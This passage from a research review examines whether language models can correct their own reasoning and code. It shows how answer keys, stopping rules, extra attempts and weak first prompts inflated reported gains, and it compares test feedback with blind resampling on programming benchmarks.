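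For example, a researcher studying intrinsic self-correction could look only at the answers that changed between right and wrong. If revision has no effect on accuracy, each change is equally likely to be a repair or a spoiled answer. The researcher could start with one unit of money and multiply it by 1.5 after each repair and by 0.5 after each spoiled answer. Eight repairs in a row would turn the one unit into about 25.6.

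These methods don't help with the inflation that comes from stopping within a problem, where every change is a repair. The blind resampler with 50 easy and 50 hard problems makes nine repairs on average in its first retry. A sign test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gives a p-value of 0.004 for nine repairs and no spoiled answers. That is well below Pocock's threshold for five checks, and the imaginary money would reach 38 units. All of these methods would correctly show a significant gain, because accuracy does rise, but they can't show that the model corrected itself.

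Adding rounds until the gain is significant is worse than adding problems until it is, because new problems can shrink an apparent gain, while under a stop-on-success rule another round can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. A researcher who keeps adding rounds will eventually find a significant gain, as long as the model has some chance of solving enough of the remaining problems. Sequential methods become useful again when the null hypothesis is that revision does no better than blind resampling with a matched budget. A blind resampler would then pass the test no more often than the chosen false-alarm rate.

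## What happened to reported gains when the correct answers were withheld?

In March 2023, three research groups published methods that have a language model criticize and revise its own answers. When they tested reasoning, two of the groups used the correct answers during the revision process, and the third tried this in an appendix. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues ran such tests without the correct answers, and the gains disappeared.

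### RCI and Reflexion

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, introduced RCI, a prompting method in which a model "Recursively Criticizes and Improves" its output. Most of the paper is about operating web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it also covers eight tests of arithmetic and common sense. An early version of GPT-3.5, running at temperature zero, first answered each question. It then reviewed and revised the answer under the two prompts from the gift-bag example, the first of which told it to "find problems with your answer". The software stopped the loop when the answer matched the key, or after two rounds. An appendix gives results for the same method without the key:

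| Test | First answer | RCI with the key | RCI without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| MultiArith | 94.5% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| AddSub | 88.6% | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| SVAMP | 80.7% | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| SingleEq | 86.6% | 94.5% | 83.1% |
| AQuA | 60.2% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6% | 68.1% | 46.1% |
| StrategyQA | 48.4% | 61.8% | 48.8% |

With the answer key, accuracy rose on all eight tests, by about 6 points on average. Without it, accuracy fell on seven of the eight, and average accuracy fell by about 5 points. The largest gain with the key was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right.

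Kim and colleagues disclosed all this. In their main text, they mention the stopping rule and warn that performance drops without it. They also say that RCI without the answer key matches the first answer on half of the eight tests, but the scores are within two points on only three. They even criticized Reflexion, a rival method, for needing to be told whether each attempt succeeded.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described that method the same month. After each failed attempt, a model writes a note about what went wrong, and the software adds up to three of these notes to the prompt for the next attempt. One test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which call for facts from several Wikipedia articles. The software compared each answer with the key, told the model whether it was correct, and retried only the failures, giving up on a question after three failures in a row.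 When the researchers supplied the relevant passages, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68 to 80 percent and GPT-3.5's from 57 to 71. Shinn and colleagues write that the model corrected its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The model never saw the answer, but the software used it to decide which questions to retry, so the model had no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

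The Reflexion experiments included two controls, but both still used the answer key. In the first, a control for repeated guessing, the model retried its failures without notes at a temperature of 0.7 and solved none of them. This is surprising because it implies that the model had almost no chance on any question it had missed once. In the second, the model saw its last attempt but no note, and it scored 8 points lower than with full Reflexion. The notes probably helped, though 8 points is only eight questions.

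For programming, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests in place of the answer key. GPT-4 rose from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval but fell from 80 to 77 percent on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. On MBPP, 16 percent of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. They also tried removing the tests on 50 hard Rust problems. The model solved 60 percent with its first program, 68 percent with tests and notes, and 52 percent with notes alone. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the model couldn't tell when a program was correct, so it kept editing and broke some that worked.

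### Self-Refine's oracle variant

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model give feedback on its own output and revise it for up to four rounds, without an answer key. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, which included writing dialogue, creating acronyms and making code faster, but they hardly changed on mathematics. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 percent, ChatGPT (a later version of GPT-3.5) went from 74.8 to 75.0, and GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the problems was that everything looked good.

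In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to select only wrong answers for revision. GPT-3.5 then reached 68.9 percent accuracy, ChatGPT 76.2 percent and GPT-4 93.8 percent.

The answer key compensated for opposite weaknesses in Self-Refine and RCI. Self-Refine's feedback approved nearly every answer, so the key helped mostly by identifying errors. With RCI, the key mostly kept the model from changing correct answers, because the prompt led it to change too much. The published score rose in both cases, but it doesn't show which weakness the key compensated for.

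### The same loops with and without the key

Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, chose tests on which earlier papers had reported large gains. They used the RCI prompts for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, with added instructions about answer format, and the Reflexion prompts for HotpotQA, without supplying any passages. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each, to save money. Both answered the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion paper. Both ran at temperature 1, with at most two rounds of revision:

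| Model and test | First answer | With the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 49% | 43% |

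All six gains became losses after two rounds. Some losses were tiny. GPT-3.5 lost only a single question on HotpotQA, and Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their further analysis because the test was so small. More important, no gain survived, even on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 had gained 8.4 points with the answer key on more than a thousand problems.

The drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least 44 percent of its correct answers, and more if any of its correct final answers were wrong at first. One question was what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. The model correctly chose "puncture wound". When asked to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords in matches and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test are often loosely relevant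 to the question, so a model looking for a problem can easily switch to one of them.

Random guessing, as calculated earlier, would have produced most of GPT-3.5's gain on these questions with the key.

### Extra answers and incomplete first prompts

Revision can look better than it is even without an answer key. Huang and colleagues also examined multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. They repeated an earlier experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5, but used the full GSM8K test set instead of 100 problems. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. Debate, which used no answer key, raised this to 83.2 percent after one round and 83.0 percent after two.

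But two rounds of debate use nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency, gave 88.2 percent accuracy. Voting with six responses gave 85.3 percent, also higher than debate. This suggests that the copies gained from having several answers to choose from, and that reading one another's criticism made the choice worse.

The remaining problem is that the first prompt can leave out part of the task. In one Self-Refine test, the model has to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't clearly require every word, but the feedback prompt included a question about which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44 to 67 percent after self-correction. Huang and colleagues added one line to the first prompt with an instruction to include all the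 words, and GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 percent on its first attempt. Running the original self-correction prompts on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

This is also relevant to Self-Refine's other gains, since a feedback prompt can pass on instructions as well as criticism, but it doesn't show that all of those gains were spurious. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning and accept that models may judge the style or safety of a text better than they judge a chain of calculations.

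### The 2024 survey

In June 2024, Kamoi and colleagues published a survey of the whole field that extended this criticism. One of its tables lists four well-known studies whose settings overstated self-correction:

| Study | Problem identified |
|---|---|
| RCI | The key decided when to stop |
| Reflexion, on HotpotQA | The feedback came from matching answers to the key |
| Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method for making outputs less harmful | The first prompt didn't ask for a harmless answer |
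| Self-Refine | The first prompt had weak or wrong instructions or examples |

Kamoi and colleagues argue that a study of self-correction should start from the best answer the model can give with the same information it will have when revising. Otherwise, the study measures how well the model recovers from a bad prompt. In some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples had the wrong target labels in the first prompt but the correct ones in the revision prompts.

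The survey concludes that no earlier study had shown successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24 and can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. The survey found much better evidence for revision with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and for models trained at large scale to give feedback or revise.

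In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues identify feedback as the bottleneck. Models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce such feedback themselves. Kamoi and colleagues also argue that researchers should try strong revision prompts before concluding that revision fails, and note that most studies, including that of Huang and colleagues, had used simple ones.

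### A better way to check

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied to Huang and colleagues with a different way of checking answers. Their method, ProCo, hides one fact from the question, supplies the model's answer instead, and has the model work out the hidden fact. It never asks the model to find problems. Suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the model answers that they have 41 together. The check asks how many books Keith has if Jason has 21 and the total is 41. If the model gets 20, ProCo keeps the answer. Otherwise it asks the original question again, adding that the answer is probably not 41. ProCo repeats this process at most three times, without using the correct answer.

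With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 78.6 to 87.1 percent on GSM8K, from 51.3 to 65.2 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and from 72.9 to 75.5 on CommonSenseQA. The RCI prompts without a key lowered all three scores, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also counted the changed answers on GSM8K. ProCo spoiled 2.5 percent and fixed 8.2 percent, while RCI spoiled 9.1 percent and fixed 7.6. The two methods fixed about as many, so ProCo's advantage came almost entirely from leaving correct answers alone. (These counts imply a net gain of 5.7 points for ProCo, less than the 8.5 in the accuracy results.)

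The check can still pass a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake when solving the problem and when checking it. In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 discounted the absent friends twice and got 18 dollars. ProCo might hide the 16 friends and ask how many Christina invited if she spent 18 dollars. Calculated correctly, 18 dollars buys 9 bags, enough for 12 invited friends rather than 16, so the check would catch the error. But a model that applied the discount twice again would go from 9 to 12 to 16, matching the hidden number, and keep its wrong answer.

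The GPT-4 results are much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues report that ProCo raised the accuracy of a January 2024 version of GPT-4 from 95.5 to 97.6 percent on GSM8K, from 82.0 to 86.7 on CommonSenseQA and from 49 to 61 on HotpotQA. But all three starting scores, and the three scores for RCI, are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for GPT-4 as of August 2023. Six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the baselines come from the older model, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to ProCo and how much to the newer model.

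The GPT-3.5 results don't have this problem, and they are good evidence that a model can sometimes correct itself without an answer key. They also fit the survey's conclusion fairly well, because ProCo turns a question into one that is easier to check.

### Did the critics' prompts invite the damage?

The prompt "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems, so a model that has learned to follow instructions may invent one. A test using this prompt could therefore measure instruction-following as much as judgment. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works across several models when the prompt doesn't push the model toward changing its answer and the temperature is zero.

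Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to prevent losses. Kim and colleagues used that setting throughout, and RCI without the answer key still lost 5 points on GSM8K and 18 on CommonSenseQA.

The objection to the prompt is better founded, although Huang and colleagues had taken it from RCI, the method whose gains they were checking. They had also tested more neutral prompts, at temperature zero, on 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. One included an instruction to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Another was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds with this second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5 to 91.0 percent on GSM8K and from 84.0 to 83.5 on CommonSenseQA, a net loss of one question on each. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent on GSM8K and from 64.0 to 43.0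 on CommonSenseQA.

Neutral wording nearly eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's loss of accuracy but didn't produce a gain, and GPT-3.5 still lost accuracy. The leading prompt probably explains part of GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA, but it can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo, with a neutral prompt, didn't correct more answers than it spoiled.

Stav and colleagues provide stronger support for the defenders. In their 2026 experiments, revision without an answer key improved on the first answer most consistently where answers were easy to check, as in the satisfiability problems described earlier. Some stronger models gained little, and some weaker ones couldn't revise well. The study didn't compare revision with drawing extra answers, so it can't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

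### Reasoning models

Most of this argument concerned models that answered immediately and revised only when someone asked. But OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to recognize its mistakes and refine its thinking, according to a late addition to Kamoi and colleagues' survey. Such models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often go back over earlier work. This looks like self-correction, and the model does it without access to an answer key.

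Several studies from 2025 checked how often a model's reflection changes its answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning and examined the text after it. Across various models and tests, the later text mostly repeated or justified that answer and seldom overturned it. Accuracy improved mainly because the first candidates were better. The study proposes stopping reflection early when more of it is unlikely to change the answer. Its measurements start at the first complete answer, so they don't count mistakes that a model notices and fixes before then.

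*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) derived an answer from the first reasoning step alone and sorted questions by whether that answer was right. Two small open models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B, recovered from wrong first steps less often than people commonly assume, and the paper calls their ability to self-correct overstated. Some of this may be due to difficulty, since questions that produce a wrong first step are probably harder. The models also wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one, which suggests that they weren't good at telling the two apart.

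Reasoning models often check an answer after giving it, which is close to the setting that Huang and colleagues tested. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined these checks in QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The checks corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Most repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information about what might be wrong.

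In small and mid-sized models, an apparent correction may be only a change in format. If the grading software can't find the answer in a model's first response, it marks the response wrong, even if the mathematics is right. A revision that states the same answer more clearly then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer in 29 combinations of model and task, across three model families. Revision raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others, but nearly all of that variation came from format. The effect of changes from one readable answer to another was small and stayed about the same. Huang and colleagues had guarded against the format problem by adding format instructions to the RCI prompts. Their GPT-3.5 started 11 points higher on CommonSenseQA than Kim and colleagues' did, though it was also a newer version.

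More recent work considers using revision selectively. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) examines whether signals available before a revision can predict whether it will help, and whether a gate trained on those signals does better than always revising or never revising. Some of the models it tests have already reasoned at length before the extra revision. The gate has to decide whether to send an answer back for another attempt without using the answer key, whereas the 2023 experiments used the key to make that decision.

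## Does feedback beat the same number of fresh attempts?

When a program fails its tests, the test software can give the model the input that caused the failure, the program's output and the expected output. Programmers often have tests while they work, so this feedback is more realistic than an answer key. But a loop that uses it also gives the model extra attempts, which can raise the score even without the feedback.

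Researchers measure what feedback adds by comparing it with blind resampling, giving both methods the same number of attempts or tokens and using the same tests to decide when each stops. Because both rely on those tests, neither is intrinsic self-correction, but any difference between them should come from what the model saw before its next attempt.

### Repairing programs or writing new ones

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's open model Code Llama 13B on HumanEval and on 300 programming puzzles drawn at random from APPS. A model first wrote several programs for a problem. If none passed the tests, it received each failed program with its error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. Olausson and colleagues counted every draft and repair,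 and compared the result with that of the same number of independent programs. For example, ten drafts with one repair each count as 20 programs, so the baseline is pass@20.

GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many APPS problems with ten drafts and one repair of each as with 20 independent programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs. The best split between drafts and repairs that Olausson and colleagues tried gave GPT-4 a relative gain of 8 percent. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on the same problems, and only with the largest numbers of drafts.

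Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right and can be repaired. Most self-correction loops repeatedly revise a single draft, which is closer to the split between drafts and repairs that did worse than independent programs.

A high repair rate doesn't show that repairing beats starting again. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8 percent of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.7 percent on interview-level ones, but fresh programs also pass more often on easier problems. Olausson and colleagues found that the pass rates for repairs and fresh programs rise and fall together, and they couldn't predict which would be higher on a given set of problems.

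They suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair, so they had 16 people, nearly all graduate students, explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6 percent of the time with the human explanations and 33.3 percent with its own. The experiment didn't compare repairs with fresh programs, so it shows that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones, but not that good explanations beat resampling. In a separate experiment, the two weaker models beat their resampling baselines when a stronger model explained the faults.

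### How much detail GPT-4 could use

Stechly and colleagues varied how much the feedback revealed. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains and used a sound verifier, which accepts only correct answers, to decide when to stop. The domains were the Game of 24; graph coloring, in which connected points must have different colors; Blocksworld, in which the model plans moves to rearrange blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning problems with unfamiliar names.

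After a wrong answer, Stechly and colleagues prompted the model again with all its earlier attempts and one of three kinds of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. In the Game of 24, the error feedback gave the value of the proposed expression, such as 12 instead of 24. They also tested blind resampling with the same verifier.

| Domain | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 blind samples | 25 blind samples |
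|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds, so comparing them with 15 blind samples matches the number of attempts. Stechly and colleagues added the 25-sample column because blind prompts are much shorter. By the fifteenth round, a feedback prompt contains 14 failed attempts, while a blind prompt contains only the puzzle.

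On the Game of 24, telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised accuracy from 5 to 36 percent, and naming the error raised it to 38 percent. Both figures are above the 28 percent for 15 fresh attempts without feedback, but with only 100 puzzles, gaps of 8 and 10 points could be chance. On graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, fresh attempts did about as well as any of the feedback, and more detailed feedback didn't help.

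Blocksworld is the exception. When the verifier identified the first error, GPT-4 reached 87 percent, compared with 68 percent for 15 blind samples and 72 percent for 25. When told only that its plan was wrong, it reached 60 percent, so the gain came from the content of the message. A typical message names the first move that can't be made and the condition it violates, which is close to an instruction for fixing the plan. The messages in Mystery Blocksworld contain the same kind of information, but GPT-4 gained nothing from them, apparently because it couldn't use that information when the names were unfamiliar.

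Most of the improvement in the other domains depended on the verifier. GPT-4 scored 28 percent on the Game of 24 when the verifier could pick out a correct answer from 15 attempts at each puzzle, but only 6 percent when Stechly and colleagues took the most common answer instead. When GPT-4 judged and criticized its own answers, it scored 3 percent on the Game of 24 and 2 percent on graph coloring, less than with a single attempt. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings, which helps explain the low scores.

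### Placebos for the error message

Unlike a blind retry, a retry with test feedback gives the model its failed program, the fact that it failed, and information about how it failed. Three studies from 2026 used placebo feedback, such as a bare notice that the program was wrong, to separate the effects of these differences. Placebo feedback has the form of real feedback but no diagnostic content.

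One of them is *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, in which Yuvraj Verma gave small Qwen2.5-Coder models from Alibaba up to eight retries on the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Besides the blind and placebo retries described earlier, Verma tested two kinds of real feedback. In one, the model saw its failed program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In the other, it also had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. All four arms started from the same first programs and stopped at the first success:

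| Model size | No retry | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, retrying with test feedback scored 12.2 points higher than not retrying, while blind resampling scored 18.3 points higher. A paper without a resampling arm could report the 12.2-point gain as successful debugging, even though feedback scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling. At 7 billion parameters, no arm differed significantly from blind resampling.

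Real test output did not measurably outperform the placebo at any size. This is a little surprising, because the feedback quoted failing inputs from the same tests used for scoring, which should have given it an advantage.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that test output helped, but not enough to beat blind resampling. İşcan used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and problems from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, the corresponding extension of HumanEval. The experiment covered 290 problem-model pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each of five arms made four new attempts at every pair. A program had to pass hidden tests as well as the visible ones to count as a solution.

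| What the model saw besides the problem | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| A failed program and the facts of up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The test facts alone | 15 |
| A failed program and generic reminders (placebo) | 11 |
| A failed program alone | 8 |

İşcan compared the arms by their discordant pairs, the cases that one arm solved and the other didn't. Blind resampling beat showing only the failed program, 25 to 7. Adding test facts to the failed program beat adding placebo reminders, 22 to 7, so the content of the facts seems to have mattered. But the failed program with test facts tied with blind resampling, 20 to 20, so the facts only made up for the harm of showing the failed program.

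The even split, with only six pairs solved by both arms, doesn't necessarily mean that feedback and resampling suit different problems. Each arm solved only 9 percent of the pairs, and two separate runs of blind resampling might overlap just as little.

The benefit of the test facts is also less certain than the main comparison suggests. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, outcomes differed on only four. The placebo did better on three of those, but four pairs are too few to show much. İşcan (2026) later tested prompts containing patterns learned from earlier errors in *Form, Not Content?*. On 40 hard pairs, scored only by visible tests, these prompts solved 10 and a placebo without the error content solved 12.

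### Pointing to the fault

Tests can also indicate where a fault is likely to be. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, examined whether this helps larger models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The method gives each line of a failed program a score based on the tests that run it:

suspicion = failing tests that run the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line)

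Suppose a program fails two tests. A line that both failing tests run and no passing test runs scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. If six passing tests also run that line, its score falls to 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5.

In the first arm, the model rewrote the highest-scoring lines and kept the code before and after them fixed. In the placebo arm, it rewrote the same number of lines elsewhere in the program. The third arm used blind resampling. The model made 16 attempts per failure in each arm.

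Fresh programs did much better than targeted edits. Of the 176 failures that Jha could compare, fresh programs solved 49 and targeted edits solved 12. Only fresh programs solved 40 of them, and only edits solved 3. For Mistral Small 24B, which Jha tested separately, those counts were 25 and 0. The exception was Gemma 4 26B, for which the two methods didn't differ significantly.

The location probably helped. Targeted edits beat edits elsewhere by 11 to 1 across the three original models combined, but the difference wasn't significant for any single model.

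Jha's main comparison relied on a stronger set of tests than a user would have. Of the 488 programs that failed at the start, 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. Others failed a visible test, but the scores didn't narrow the fault to a small enough part of the program. Visible tests gave a usable location for only 44 failures, or 9.0 percent, while the stronger tests gave one for 177. On those 44, fresh programs led 10 to 2, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

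The 212 programs that passed every visible test would also end a real blind resampling loop, which would stop once its first program passed those tests. Jha's fresh programs could solve such problems because the experiment drew 16 of them regardless of the visible test results, then used the hidden tests to look for a correct one.

Jha's targeted edits also relied on a narrow form of feedback. The model didn't see the failing input or the expected output, and it couldn't change anything outside the chosen lines. So the result is stronger evidence against making small edits at a suspected fault than against showing a model its test results.

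### Copying the failed attempt

Verma attributes the harm from showing a model its failed program to anchoring, meaning that the model stays too close to that program. To measure this, Verma scored the textual similarity between each attempt and the previous one, with 1 meaning identical code, and counted scores above 0.95 as near-copies. Under blind resampling, 2 to 14 percent of retries were near-copies, compared with 33 to 68 percent when the model saw its failed program.

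The arm with a written diagnosis produced about a third fewer near-copies than the arm with test feedback alone, and it solved at least as many problems at every size. This is consistent with copying being harmful, but the diagnosis may have helped in other ways. A near-copy also isn't always a wasted attempt, since changing one character can fix a program.

Telling the model that its solution had failed wasn't the main problem. İşcan tested this in a sixth arm, in which the model read that its solution had failed and that it should write a corrected, different one, but didn't see the failed program. This arm solved 23 of the 290 pairs, close to the 26 for blind resampling and far above the 8 for the same instruction with the failed program.

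The failed program also made İşcan's prompts nearly three times as long, and long prompts might distract small models. Verma checked this by adding two correct programs for other problems to the prompt, which made no significant difference. But that test used first attempts on all the problems, not retries on the ones the model had failed, so it only partly answers the objection.

Verma also found that anchoring hurt weaker models more. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, the effect of placebo feedback relative to blind resampling had a correlation of 0.96 with first-attempt accuracy. Verma attributes this to weaker models copying worse first programs.

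Part of that correlation comes from how many problems each model had left to retry. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost 13.8 points and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B lost 6.9, but DeepSeek had failed about 302 problems on its first attempt and Qwen about 152, so the loss was about 17 percent of first-attempt failures for both. For the two strongest models, it was about 11 percent (DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B) and 6 percent (Qwen2.5-Coder 7B). The harm seems to shrink for better models, but less steadily than the correlation suggests.

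İşcan's results give some support to the idea that the quality of the failed program matters. In the 109 pairs where the best earlier program passed at least a third of the visible tests but not all, the model solved 10 more when shown the failed program with test facts than with blind resampling. In the 159 pairs where the best earlier program passed none, the model solved 8 fewer when shown the failed program with test facts. İşcan made this split after seeing the results. In later experiments on the near misses, showing the model its own program did no better than a placebo.

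In Jha's experiment, 48.9 percent of targeted edits reproduced the removed lines exactly, while only 10.2 percent of fresh attempts reproduced the failed program. The surrounding code may have led the model back to what it had written before. But copying can't fully explain why targeted edits did worse, because among attempts that changed the program, 8.5 percent of targeted edits succeeded, compared with 11.3 percent of fresh programs. When Jha let the model rewrite a wider stretch of code, typically five lines instead of one, exact copies fell below 5 percent, but the edits still succeeded less often than fresh programs.

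### Attempts or tokens

The comparison can change when researchers count tokens instead of attempts. In Jha's experiment, a targeted edit took 21.7 tokens on average and a fresh program took 371.1, so comparing equal numbers of attempts gives the edits far fewer tokens. Sixteen edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh program, but they solved only 6.8 percent of the failures, while the single fresh program solved 10.1 percent. Targeted edits did better only when the budget was too small for even one fresh program.

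When the model rewrites the whole program in either case, blind resampling tends to use fewer tokens than feedback. At 1.5 billion parameters, Verma's models generated 63,000 tokens under blind resampling, 129,000 with test feedback and 345,000 with feedback and a diagnosis. Blind resampling used fewer partly because it succeeded, and therefore stopped, sooner. These figures exclude the tokens read in the prompt, and including them would widen the gap.

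Olausson and colleagues also repeated their comparison using token counts, including the tokens in the explanations, and saw broadly the same pattern. Repair did somewhat worse when the model worked on one program at a time and moved on to a new draft only after its repairs had failed. People are likely to use a chat assistant for programming in this way.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Feedback did better than fresh attempts in some comparisons with larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval. Repair scored higher for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3 percent against 90.9) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6 against 86.0), but lower for Llama 3.1 8B (76.8 against 79.9). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7 percent either way. The largest of these gaps is six problems out of 164. The repairs also ran at temperature zero and the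 independent samples at 0.8, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

Arimbur concludes that repair also uses fewer tokens than resampling (112,000 compared with 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B). But repair stopped at the first success, while the resampling total covers five samples for every problem, including those that the first sample solved. Llama made about 236 attempts in the repair loop and 820 under resampling, so it averaged about 475 tokens per attempt in the repair loop and 280 under resampling. Resampling would probably have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped at the first success.

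*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) provides a larger comparison, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, repair attempts with feedback that included the values of a program's variables as it ran solved 299 of 1,014 hard cases, while the same number of fresh attempts solved 227. (These counts give 29.5 percent for feedback and 22.4 percent for fresh attempts, though the paper's abstract gives 26.7 percent for feedback.) On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 cases and repair attempts solved 22, which wasn't a significant difference.

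The way researchers choose hard problems can also favor one method. İşcan kept only pairs on which eight independent samples had failed, so blind resampling was already doing badly on the remaining problems. Adnan and Kuhn kept only problems that a repair loop with ordinary error messages had failed to solve in six attempts, which puts repair at a disadvantage instead. Fresh programs could still solve 22 percent of the BigCodeBench problems that the repair loop had failed to solve. Neither study shows which method would do better on all the problems that a model fails at first.

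There is much less evidence on the strongest models. Arimbur tested repair on two Gemini 2.5 models but left them out of the comparison with resampling because of the cost. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, tested models as large as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on competition problems, and Adnan and Kuhn cite their work as evidence that repeated repair can do worse than repeated sampling. All these models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. It is risky to assume that small models' trouble with feedback carries over to the best models, because the gap narrows in Verma's results and repair produces gains in Arimbur's.

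Most of these experiments also used short, self-contained programs, which a model can easily rewrite from scratch. In a large software project, a failed attempt may contain hours of correct work that a fresh attempt would have to repeat. Jha cites research by Luan and colleagues on longer tasks, in which several models work together. Returning to a suspected mistake and continuing from there with guidance repaired about 20 percent of 536 failures, while rerunning without guidance repaired about 7 percent.

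## When feedback does win, what in it does the work?

Feedback can help a model without diagnosing its mistake, for example by giving advice that would have been just as useful before the first attempt, or by listing valid answers to choose from. A gain over blind resampling shows that the message helped, but not which part of it. Researchers can find out by changing the message and checking whether the gain remains.

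### Test results from the wrong problem

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two Llama 3.1 models to use test results on competition programming problems. A model had up to three attempts at each problem and stopped when a program passed the public tests. Hidden tests then decided the score. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 27.4 percent of the problems with feedback and 26.2 percent with three independent programs written without feedback. After training, it solved 40.1 percent with feedback and 30.3 percent without.

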